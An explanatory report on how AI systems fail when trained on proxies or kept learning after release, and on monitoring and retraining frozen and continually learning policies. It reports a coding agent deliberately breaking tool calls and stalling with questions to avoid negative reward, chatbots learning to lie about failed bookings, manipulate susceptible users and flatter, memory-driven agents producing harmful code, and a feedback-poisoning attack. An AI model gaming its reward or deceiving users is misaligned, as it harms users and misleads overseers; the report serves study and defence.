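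*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied memory in more realistic work. In the first experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of real software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then put these strategies in its context and asked it for harmful code.

| Response to requests for harmful code | Without memory | With memory |
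|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Produced working harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The agent had learned its strategies from ordinary programming, and its weights were the same in the tests with and without memory. Notes about completing coding tasks may have made it treat every request as another task to complete. However, this comparison doesn't show whether the strategies themselves caused the harm or whether any long text about programming would have had a similar effect.

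#### Following past success

The second experiment tested proxy failure more directly. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained invented memories of an agent's past actions and the feedback it had received, followed by a new request. The past feedback favoured an action that would be wrong for the new request. In one medical case, the agent's history favoured reassurance. When a user said they had been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured them and suggested deep breathing.

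Seven leading models, including GPT-5, were tested on these cases. In more than 60% of cases, top models repeated what had succeeded before, against the interests of the user or of the business they were working for. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. Without the memories, none of the seven gave an unsafe response, so the memories caused the failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro also served as a judge alongside a human, but it is unlikely to have favoured itself because it came out worst.

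The 60% figure measures how often a model follows a misleading record once it has one. It doesn't estimate how often agents fail in service, because the researchers wrote the memories to make a bad action look successful. An agent in service might rarely build up such a record, or might do so quickly if its operator rewards high customer ratings.

In a third experiment, a customer service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B built its own record over 100 rounds of simulated conversations. The researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had refunded a customer who made an unreasonable request, and the customer had given it a high rating. The agent then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. A single misleading success may be enough to change an agent that learns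 from memory, though the timing here is approximate because each of the ten test requests changes the measured rate by ten percentage points.

Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules helped somewhat. The average rate of unsafe responses in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, and the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%.

*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later applied the memory test to six smaller models. Before any further training, these models resisted the misleading memories 54% to 73% of the time, more often than the leading models in the original study. Self-training on coding or reasoning tasks then reduced resistance in five of the six. Training can therefore affect how easily a bad memory misleads a model, even if the training data contains no such memories.

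#### Tools and workflows

Agents can also store programs they have written, and a program's success on one task is weak evidence that it is safe for the next. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task, such as extracting files from an archive, followed by a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In some cases the stored program had a security flaw, and in others the agent used a sound program without the necessary checks.

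In the last experiment, a search program rearranged an agent's steps over 20 rounds to maximize its score on a coding benchmark. The highest-scoring arrangement generated three solutions independently and combined them into a final answer. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the arrangement looked harmless. When the three solutions differed, the final step tended to select the most detailed one, so for a harmful request it could select a working attack over a harmless simulation.

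## Where do proxy failures appear when learning continues?

A policy that keeps learning can find a new exploit after release, and each update can then make that exploit more common. In the previous section, 2% of the headline writer's headlines were misleading. Suppose it now learns from clicks, and each update raises the odds of a misleading headline by 5%. After 80 updates, more than half of its headlines would be misleading. That would take about 17 days if a new checkpoint goes out every five hours.

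Jackson and colleagues warn that a model in live training can learn to exploit any stage between the user and the weights, from response logging to the reward formula. It can also raise its reward by changing the people who give feedback, and outsiders can deliberately send it false feedback.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer sometimes makes invalid tool calls, such as commands that can't run. Cursor originally left those examples out of the training data. Composer then learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so let it avoid a negative reward.

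Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt is worth

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

A broken call removes the example from the data, so it counts as a reward of 0. With these rewards, breaking the call earns more on average than trying whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

Training can favour an action that never appears in the data. Discarded examples contribute nothing to a policy gradient, so no update directly reinforces the broken call. But honest attempts at hard tasks earn −0.4 on average, so the updates make them less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely.

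The exploit can also make the training figures look better. Suppose Composer gets 100 easy tasks, with an 80% chance of success, and 100 hard ones, with a 30% chance, and earns 1 for each success and −1 for each failure. If it tries them all, it completes about 110 and earns an average reward of 0.1. If it breaks the call on every hard task, it completes only about 80, but the average over the remaining examples rises to 0.6.

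Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call receives a reward of −1, Composer has a higher expected reward from honestly attempting any task it has some chance of completing. If the penalty were only −0.3, breaking the call would still have the higher expected reward on tasks with less than a 35% chance of success.

Composer's second exploit was harder to fix. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. In the example above, the question would count as 0, like the broken call, and the edit as −0.4. But Cursor couldn't treat every question as a failure, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous.

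Jackson and colleagues explain that nothing in the reward reversed this incentive, so without a correction Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour. Cursor hasn't described the new reward function.

One possible remedy is to give a question the reward for the finished task, minus a small penalty of, say, 0.1 for taking the user's time. On an ambiguous request, the user's answer might raise the chance of success from 30% to 80%. Asking then has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, compared with −0.4 for guessing. On a request that is clear but difficult, the answer doesn't help, so asking lowers the expected reward to −0.5 and Composer should attempt the edit. This remedy requires the pipeline to connect a question with an edit that Composer makes several messages later.

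### When the policy changes its users

A recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own behaviour. Such a change can be welcome. A good collision alarm, for example, alters its own data by making collisions rarer, as its designers intended.

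#### How repeated showings can push interests apart

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model how recommendations might change what a user likes. The user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the probability of a click is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

Each showing changes the interest by a small amount δ:

- after a click, μ becomes μ + δ
- after a showing without a click, μ becomes μ − δ

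The average change per showing is therefore pδ − (1 − p)δ = (2p − 1)δ. If δ is positive, interest tends to grow when the user clicks more than half the time and to shrink when the user clicks less often than that.

Suppose a site keeps showing cooking videos to two people, one who clicks on 60% of them and one who clicks on 40%. If δ is 0.01 and we ignore chance fluctuations, after 500 showings the first person clicks on about 96% and the second on about 4%. A mild difference in taste has become extreme, and both people's clicks are much easier to predict.

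How fast a user's interests become extreme depends partly on how the recommender chooses items. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues compared several methods in simulations of 5,000 steps, showing five items at each step. Recommenders that had exact information about the user and always showed the highest-ranked items pushed interests to extremes fastest. Bandit algorithms were slower because they used some showings for exploration, and random choice was slowest. A more accurate model can therefore do more harm. Exploration is only a partial remedy, because it can uncover items for which interest grows fastest. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues recommend steadily adding new items, which lets the site limit how often it shows any one of them.

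This result comes from a model rather than from data on users. The model lets interest grow without limit and leaves out everything else that shapes people's tastes. Evidence from real platforms is mixed. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook that found people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did.

#### Selecting for recommenders that change people

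A system rewarded only for predicting the next click gets no reward for changing what a user will do next month. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this is still true when someone selects among several such systems. They simulated a news site where each article shown increased the user's interest in its topic, and what users saw affected how often they returned.

One experiment compared recommenders trained in the ordinary way to predict clicks with recommenders trained under selection. The second kind were trained 20 at a time, and at intervals the least accurate fifth were replaced with copies of the most accurate fifth, with small random changes to the training settings. Selection produced accurate predictions sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. Among the more accurate recommenders, those trained with selection had changed their users more than equally accurate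 ones trained without it.

The selection step explains the difference. It compares recommenders after their effects on users have had time to improve their performance, so it can favour one that has made its users predictable. Companies do something similar when they run A/B tests and keep the version with the best results, even if each version is frozen during its test. Krueger and colleagues rotated learners among separate copies of the environment so that none would benefit from changes it had caused. This largely worked in two very simple tests but not on the simulated news site. Because they built the changes in users into the simulation, the experiment shows what selection can exploit but not how strongly real news sites change their readers.

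#### Why the data can look right

People who retrain a model can also fail to notice its influence on its data. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues founded the field of *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that affect their own outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) divides a new model's success into *learning*, or fitting the present data better, and *steering*, or moving people towards behaviour that the model predicts better.

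For example, suppose a site gives more prominence to videos with a high predicted click rate, and a video's actual click rate is 2% plus half the predicted rate. If the model predicts 2%, the actual rate is 3%. When the site retrains the model on the new data, it predicts 3%, and the actual rate rises to 3.5%. After more rounds, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 4%.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a model *performatively stable*, meaning that it is the best fit to the data it produces. They compare this state to an echo chamber. The model passes every check on current data, but that data can't show whether a different model would have done better. The site would have to vary the video's prominence to find out that half of its clicks come from the prominence the model gave it.

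Retraining doesn't always settle. In this example, the predictions would keep rising if each extra point of predicted clicks added more than one point of actual clicks. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges when the model's influence on the data is small enough and the way its errors are measured meets certain conditions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that some kinds of retraining converge even when the influence is strong. The proof requires a part of the outcome that the model doesn't affect, like the 2% in the example, and a suitable limit on the size of the model's parameters. Even when retraining converges, the model can settle on predictions that serve users badly.

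### Chatbots trained on users' approval

A chatbot can influence its users more directly than a list of videos can. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model learns repeatedly from its users' ratings.

1. The current model talked to simulated users, played by another language model.
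2. The simulated users rated the conversations, and the researchers kept those with especially good or bad ratings.
3. A training algorithm made the model more likely to produce the well-rated responses and less likely to produce the badly rated ones. The new version then began the next round.

The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The researchers designed four settings in which a harmful response could earn a good rating.

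| Setting | What the simulated user rated well | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not hearing about an error | To lie that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | A conversation in which the user took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
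| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. The same happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, real users would not all reward bad advice, so the researchers divided users into two groups. One group rewarded harmful encouragement, and the other gave sensible ratings. The model could tell the groups apart from background details about each user. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the other 98% appropriately, because each kind of answer earned good ratings from the people who received it.

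This pattern is hard to find with ordinary tests. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change after training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. At that rate, 100 random conversations would include about two with susceptible users, but a standard benchmark might include none. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training.

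The researchers also tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, although it improved some benchmark scores. The other remedy used a language model to remove conversations it classified as harmful from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and began using a different deceptive tactic, nudging users away from making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter detected this behaviour less reliably.

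The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the rules by which they rewarded harm, so the study doesn't estimate how often a commercial chatbot would learn to manipulate people. It does show that a model can learn manipulation even when only a small minority of users are susceptible, provided it can recognise those users and they give it good ratings.

#### A mental-health chatbot

In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious form of the same problem. The study comes from Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health support chatbot Ash. The researchers trained a model to predict 39 signals of Ash users' behaviour, such as agreeing, gaining an insight or returning within a few days. They could then weight each signal and choose the reply with the highest predicted total.

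Zhu and colleagues tested different reward weights for a mental-health product on 1,500 openings from real conversations, which a simulated user continued. When the reward used only two signals about agreement, the predicted chance that the user would return rose by 1.03 percentage points. Signs of distress fell by 1.80 points, and users' messages were 2.85 words shorter on average. Zhu and colleagues conclude that with rewards of this kind users were disclosing less, not feeling better.

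Other simple rewards had different faults. Rewarding long messages led users to dwell on their problems, and rewarding signs of therapeutic progress drew out more negative feelings but hardly affected whether users would return. A reward combining 26 signals avoided these faults in simulation. Slingshot then used it to train a version of Ash that retained more users in a live A/B test.

The combined reward worked better for choosing among replies that the original model already produced than for reinforcement learning, in which the model could develop new kinds of replies. Under reinforcement learning, the average reply grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much information, and users disengaged more often, although the reward penalised disengagement. This is evidence, though again from simulation and from the company itself, that a reward can pass its tests and then fail once a policy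 keeps optimising it.

### Feedback that is meant to mislead

Some feedback is dishonest. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single user with no special access could change a model's behaviour for everyone with only ordinary prompts and ratings. After training on that user's feedback along with normal feedback, the model repeated invented facts and false financial news, and wrote less secure code. A few hundred interactions were enough, and the model's performance on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

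Earlier research suggested that training on ratings mostly affects a model's tone and style. These results show that it can also change what the model states as fact, and they cast doubt on the assumption that one person's ratings have little effect when combined with everyone else's.

The experiments were laboratory tests on models of about 7 billion parameters. The main training sets contained 2,000 examples, and the attacker's feedback made up 10% of them, a far larger share than one person would have among millions of users. In response, Hillel and colleagues cite separate research which found that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. Whether the attack would work on a large commercial model also depends on how the company filters its feedback, and the study didn't test any company's filters.

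Periodic retraining has the same weakness, since stored false ratings can corrupt the next release. With continual learning, false ratings take effect sooner.

### Do live users expose exploits?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training, but argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, they write, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they want their work done, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report.

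Cheating in simulation is easier to notice than some accounts suggest. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes examining the model's attempts throughout training and merging 305 fixes across 114 sets of training environments. One environment had revealed the names of hidden tests, and another had left the published solution in the project's history. Xiaomi went further in training *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) by having a separate agent search the prepared environments for exploits, fixing those it found, and repeating the search until it found no more. A company can attack a simulated environment repeatedly to find exploits, but it can't reasonably subject its customers to the same attacks.

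The claim about users depends on whether they notice the problem and object to it, and on whether the reward or a monitor records the objection. Coding is a favourable case because a crash is hard to miss, though Composer's own exploits fit the claim poorly. A user could see that a broken call had left a task unfinished, but the pipeline discarded those examples, so a complaint about one couldn't lower the reward. Jackson and colleagues credit their monitoring, rather than users' complaints, with catching the needless questions.

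People can also object in places where the training system doesn't collect data. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected comments from people who had noticed ChatGPT's flattery, many of whom believed that OpenAI had made it agreeable on purpose to keep them using it. Such comments can alert a company's staff, but they don't lower the reward for the flattering answer unless someone changes the training data or the reward formula.

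#### When the exploit pleases people

Users have no reason to report behaviour they like. According to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), people often give good ratings to answers they find agreeable and spend more time with agreeable chatbots. The users who tried OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like it too.

Meta saw a harmless proxy failure in its own chatbot. Users can respond to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and about 0.1% of messages receive one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving the Love reward a small weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and tripling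 that weight raised it by 28%.

Training too hard on this reward taught the model to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often use a heart to close a conversation on a friendly note, so a warm goodbye is an easy way to get one. Users were therefore rewarding the behaviour rather than complaining about it. In Meta's automatic tests, scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions trained on hearts, and helpfulness fell further in the version that gave hearts more weight.

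Meta had chosen hearts with some care. Among new users, a heart rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The reward model's scores also had a correlation of 0.95 with the heart rates of ten earlier versions, though those versions hadn't been trained to earn hearts. The correlation shows that the model could predict hearts, but not that hearts would remain a good sign of satisfaction once a chatbot had learned to ask for them. Han and colleagues advise against using the score alone to approve a release.

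#### When the harm comes late

In the booking experiment, the user gave a good rating because the failed booking wasn't visible during the conversation. A real traveller might discover the lie at the airport, long after the rating had changed the model. Similarly, Composer's feedback usually arrives within an hour, but a security flaw in software may go unnoticed for months.

Suppose Composer can either hide an error with a quick patch or fix its cause. Of 100 users, 95 are satisfied with the patch after an hour and 85 with the proper fix, which takes longer. At +1 for each satisfied user and −1 for each dissatisfied one, the patch averages 0.90 and the fix 0.70. A month later, 40 of the 95 satisfied users discover that the patch only hid the error, so its true average is 0.10. If the reward counts only the first hour, training favours the patch. At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor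 could release 144 checkpoints before those 40 users complain.

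## What must be monitored in a frozen policy, and when should it be retrained?

A frozen policy stays the same while its users, tools and surroundings change, so a policy that worked well in March can do badly in September. The operator has to notice the decline, decide whether to retrain, and deploy the new policy without making things worse.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US government report, divides monitoring into six categories, which cover whether a system works as intended, runs reliably, serves its human users well, resists attack, follows the rules and benefits society. It lists detecting drift as a challenge and how often to check as an open question.

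### What can change around a fixed policy

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a hospital model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. An influx of young adults would shift the model's inputs but might improve its predictions, because young adults' risk is easier to predict. Its predictions may become unreliable if the new patients are much older than those in the training data.

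A new strain that is especially severe in children causes a *concept shift*, a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. Children's records may look the same but now indicate a higher risk. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is an action that starts to have different results in the same situation.

The goal can also change. The hospital might decide that missing a case is much worse than it had assumed, even though its patients and their illnesses have not changed. Behdin and colleagues note that people usually impose such changes.

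| What changes | Can the operator see it without outcomes? |
|---|---|
| The inputs | Yes |
| The link between inputs or actions and outcomes | No, unless the inputs change too |
| The goal | No, and outcomes don't reveal it either, so someone has to tell the operator |

A new goal often requires retraining. The steering method that Hossain and colleagues tested can raise or lower the probability of actions a frozen policy might already take, but an action with zero probability stays at zero.

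### A drift alarm and what it misses

One common drift measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose 50% of the patients in the training data were under 60, compared with 70% of this month's patients. If no other age cutoff gives a larger gap, the statistic is 0.20.

With n patients in each group, chance alone produces a gap above about 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time. For 200 patients per group, this limit is 0.136, so a gap of 0.20 sets off an alarm. For 50 per group, the limit is 0.272, so the same gap does not set off an alarm. With a million per group, a gap of 0.002 is enough, so a large operator will get alarms about differences too small to matter.

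Even a large shift can be harmless. Suppose the sepsis model is wrong for 5% of patients under 60 and 15% of older ones.

| Situation | Patients under 60 | Drift in age | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50% | None | 10% |
| More young patients arrive | 70% | 0.20 | 8% |
| A new strain raises the error rate for under-60s to 20% | 50% | 0 | 17.5% |

The alarm sounds when the model is doing better and stays silent when it is doing much worse.

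Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found the same problem in a dataset of 590,000 payments, some fraudulent. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged 190 of the 428 features, but the model's performance did not consistently decline. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, likewise note that monitors that compare only inputs can react to shifts that do not worsen a model's performance.

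Nguyen and colleagues propose a monitor meant to detect harmful shifts without the outcomes of new cases. It briefly trains a copy of the model to contradict the model's predictions on new cases while giving correct answers on old cases with known outcomes. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these aims conflict and the copy makes larger errors on the old cases. If the new cases are unfamiliar, the copy can do both, so the monitor raises an alarm when the error on the old cases is unusually low. In tests on 14 datasets, this method gave fewer false alarms about harmless shifts than most alternatives. Their proof covers only extreme shifts, and its main condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they checked it. No method of this kind can detect a new strain that leaves the patients' records unchanged.

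### Monitoring outcomes

When outcomes are available, the operator can measure performance directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises a model's expected loss too far above its normal level.

False alarms accumulate when a check is repeated. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily, gives one about every 20 days. Prinster and colleagues avoid this with a method based on betting.

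1. When a patient's outcome arrives, the monitor compares the model's error with its earlier errors. It calculates p, roughly the share of errors that are at least as large.
2. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that p will be small. One simple bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p, so p = 0.1 turns $1 into $1.40 and p = 0.9 turns it into $0.60.
3. If nothing has changed, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the gambler neither gains nor loses on average.
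4. The monitor raises an alarm if the gambler's money reaches, say, $100. If nothing has changed, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

Fourteen patients in a row with p = 0.1 would trigger an alarm. Prinster and colleagues also monitor the inputs alone and adjust the comparison for mild input shifts. If the outcome monitor raises an alarm but the input monitor shows no change, the likely cause is a concept shift.

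Any outcome monitor has to wait for outcomes. For purchases that may come 30 days after a click, it can be a month late.

### Calendar, drift or performance?

An operator can retrain on fixed dates, when a drift statistic crosses a limit, or when measured performance falls. The costs of retraining and lost performance can suggest how far apart to set fixed dates, but they don't show whether fixed dates work better than waiting for drift or a fall in performance.

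Dasari compared three triggers for retraining a model on simulated data in which the correct answers changed halfway through. The model was frozen between retrainings, and each trigger was limited to at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The first trigger retrained the model on a schedule, the second when the recent error rate passed 27%, and the third when ADWIN, a statistical test, detected a change in the error rate.

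| Trigger | Accuracy after a sudden change | After a gradual change | After repeated switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a calendar schedule worked best after a single change, whether sudden or gradual. Threshold-based retraining did better under repeated switches, but its advantage could be due to chance. Although Dasari calls ADWIN a drift trigger, here it monitored errors, so both alarms needed outcomes. Neither result shows how well an alarm based only on inputs would work.

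The threshold failed because it reacted to noise. When retraining was fast, it used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none afterwards. This was partly because the trigger averaged only the last 200 predictions. With a normal error rate of 23.8%, about one window in eight would exceed the 27% threshold by chance. A window of 2,000 predictions would almost never do so, but it would react more slowly. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against a badly set threshold than against performance triggers in general.

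Delay can also make a system skip scheduled retrainings. In one test, retraining was due every 500 steps, but training and releasing each model took 520. The system couldn't start one retraining while another was in progress, so it skipped every second one.

A model that also learned from each new example reached about 77% without full retraining, compared with 66% for a frozen model with the best retraining trigger. This favours continual learning, but only for a simple linear model that received every correct answer immediately.

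*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) objects that drift detectors ignore the cost of retraining. On electricity price data, the drift detector ADWIN retrained once on average, whether retraining was expensive or cheap. With perfect knowledge of the future, the best choice was never to retrain when it was expensive and to retrain 5.6 times on average when it was cheap. Their method instead forecasts how well the current model and possible replacements will perform, then compares the total cost of keeping the model with that of retraining. On the electricity data, it retrained 0.1 times on average when retraining was expensive and 2.5 times when it was cheap. It had the lowest overall cost of the practical methods on six of seven datasets.

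Drift triggers can still save money if performance changes slowly. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), a drift trigger cut the cost of updates over nine years by about 73% compared with regular retraining, while ranking accuracy (AUC) fell only from 66.1% to 64.1%.

Reinforcement learning can also be used to decide when to retrain a model. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, trained a contextual bandit to decide when to update a model that predicts flight delays. The bandit updated the model in 1.6% of periods, compared with 9.9% for a fixed schedule, and achieved a higher F1 score, which combines the share of delays predicted with the share of warnings that are correct. But every version performed close to chance on a measure that gives delayed and punctual flights equal weight,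 so this is weak evidence for the method.

Valli V and Ji's experiment also shows how a poor proxy can affect retraining. Only 17.5% of flights were late, so a model could be fairly accurate while missing most delays. With accuracy as its reward instead of F1, the bandit made 169 updates instead of 8, and F1 fell from 0.23 to 0.18.

A reasonable default is to retrain on a fixed schedule, add a performance alarm for sudden failures, and have someone investigate drift alarms before retraining. Dasari suggests combining a fixed schedule with a drift trigger but didn't test the combination. These studies also used prediction models, so they don't show what happens when a policy's own actions affect the data used to train its replacement.

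### Estimating a new policy's results from old logs

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records of one policy's actions to estimate how another would perform. A common method is *inverse propensity weighting*, where the *propensity* is the probability with which the old policy chose an action. The estimate is

(1/n) × Σ r × π_new(a|x) / π_old(a|x)

Here n is the number of visits, x is the situation, a is the action taken and r is its outcome. The same weights correct stale data in a policy gradient, but here they are used to evaluate a policy rather than update it.

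Suppose a site showed headline B with probability 0.2 in each of 1,000 visits, and 30 of B's showings succeeded. The estimated success rate for always showing B is (30/0.2)/1,000 = 15%. Each success counts five times because the site showed B in only about one visit in five.

The weights matter more when the probability varies. Suppose the site gets 500 visits in the morning and 500 in the evening:

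- In the morning it shows B with probability 0.1, which gives 50 showings and 2 successes.
- In the evening the probability is 0.5, which gives 250 showings and 50 successes.

B's plain success rate is 52/300, or 17.3%, but most of its showings came in the evening, when it does better. The weighted estimate is (2/0.1 + 50/0.5)/1,000 = 12%, which correctly weights morning and evening equally.

The estimate becomes unreliable when propensities are very small. In the first example, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, but if the site had shown B with probability 0.01, each success would have added 10 points to the estimate.

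If a frozen policy always shows A, then B has a propensity of zero and never appears in the log. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) explains that such a log contains no information about the rewards of actions the policy never chose. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) describes the same problem in ad auctions, where the highest bidder always wins and the losing ads never appear.

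A frozen policy can avoid this problem by making some random choices with fixed probabilities. The system should log these probabilities with each action. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) recommends keeping every action's probability above a small minimum. But choosing completely at random can waste data. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), completely random choices produced very inaccurate estimates for a policy that used only the ten best actions, because most of the records were of other actions.

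If the policy makes no random choices, the operator can sometimes compare cases near its cutoff. If a site shows B only to readers with a predicted interest above 50%, readers at 49% and 51% are nearly alike. Comparing them gives some information about B's effect on readers near the cutoff, but not on readers at 10%. An estimate from logs recorded before a concept shift may also be wrong after it.

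### Replacing a frozen policy in stages

A good estimate from old logs is not enough reason to deploy a new policy to all users. An operator can replace the old policy in five steps.

1. Collect fresh data from the changed conditions and keep some of it for testing. After a concept shift, older records may teach the new policy the wrong response.
2. Run regression tests on cases that the old policy handled well, including rare but serious ones. A policy that fixes 50 cases and breaks 40 has a better average, but the 40 may matter more.
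3. Run the new policy in *shadow*. It receives live inputs and the system records its choices, but only the old policy's choices take effect. This reveals crashes, delays and disagreements, but not how users would respond to the new choices.
4. Release the new policy to a small share of users. To reliably detect a fall in click rate from 5% to 4.5%, a site needs about 29,000 views of each version. At 1% of a million daily views, that takes three days.
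5. Keep the old version ready to restore, along with the settings and data formats it needs. Behdin and colleagues recommend a similar fallback for policies that keep learning.

Rare faults take longer to find. If a fault affects one session in 10,000, a limited release needs about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. The operator should also decide in advance which results would stop the release, since OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

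### When the weights stay fixed but the agent changes

A language-model agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt, tools, memory and settings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes outside the model that made the company's coding agent worse in March and April 2026.

| Change | Effect | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort reduced from high to medium | Users found the agent less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
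| A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | The agent became forgetful and repetitive | 26 March to 10 April |
| New prompt instructions limited the length of its messages | One evaluation showed a 3% drop | 16 to 20 April |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems. The prompt change had passed several weeks of testing, and the drop appeared only when engineers removed instructions one at a time and used a broader set of tests. Users' reports helped Anthropic find all three faults.

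Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the prompt. If a change might make the agent less capable, it also plans to release the change gradually and to use *soak periods*, during which staff watch the change before releasing it more widely.

Operators can apply the same checks to tools and memory. If a supplier upgrades a search tool to return ten results instead of three, this changes what the model reads. Memory can change behaviour without a new release, as with the customer service agent that learned to give refunds for high ratings. The operator should save copies of the memory, because restoring an earlier prompt and weights won't restore the earlier behaviour if the agent still reads newer notes. The operator should also repeat the regression tests regularly with the current memory loaded.

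## What must be monitored in a policy that keeps learning?

A policy that keeps learning can change faster than people can test it. At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could release about 34 versions of Composer a week. If outside experts spend three days looking for faults in one version, Cursor could release another 14 before they report. Most of their findings would probably still apply, because consecutive versions differ only slightly, but small differences add up, and nobody would know which findings were out of date.

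### What an operator can test on every update

Developers can run an automatic test on every checkpoint if the test takes less time than the interval between updates. Such tests might include programming tasks with known solutions, harmful requests the model should refuse, and a fixed set of inputs for comparing the new version's choices with the old version's.

Other checks take longer than five hours. Experts need days to attack a model properly, and some harm takes weeks to reach users. A suite of 1,000 tasks would usually miss a fault that affects one session in 10,000. The operator can run slower tests on one checkpoint a week, or whenever the policy has moved a certain distance from the last fully tested version.

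Testing the learning process itself also helps. Behdin and colleagues recommend disturbing the rewards, observations or environment during development to see how the learner reacts. For example, engineers could give a copy of the learner simulated ratings in which 1% of users always reward flattery, then count the updates before it starts to flatter them. From the result, engineers can learn something about versions that don't exist yet, which they can't do by testing one checkpoint.

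### Safeguards from the log to the rollback

Before each update, software should check the incoming data and the code that turns it into reward. Composer's broken tool calls should have shown up as a rising share of discarded examples. Capping each account's contribution makes it harder for a few users to plant false information. Engineers can also test the reward code on examples they have ranked themselves, although this finds only the exploits that someone has thought of. For example, Jackson and colleagues mention that a model may split code into needlessly small functions to improve a complexity score. An engineer could split up a good program in the same way and confirm that its reward doesn't rise.

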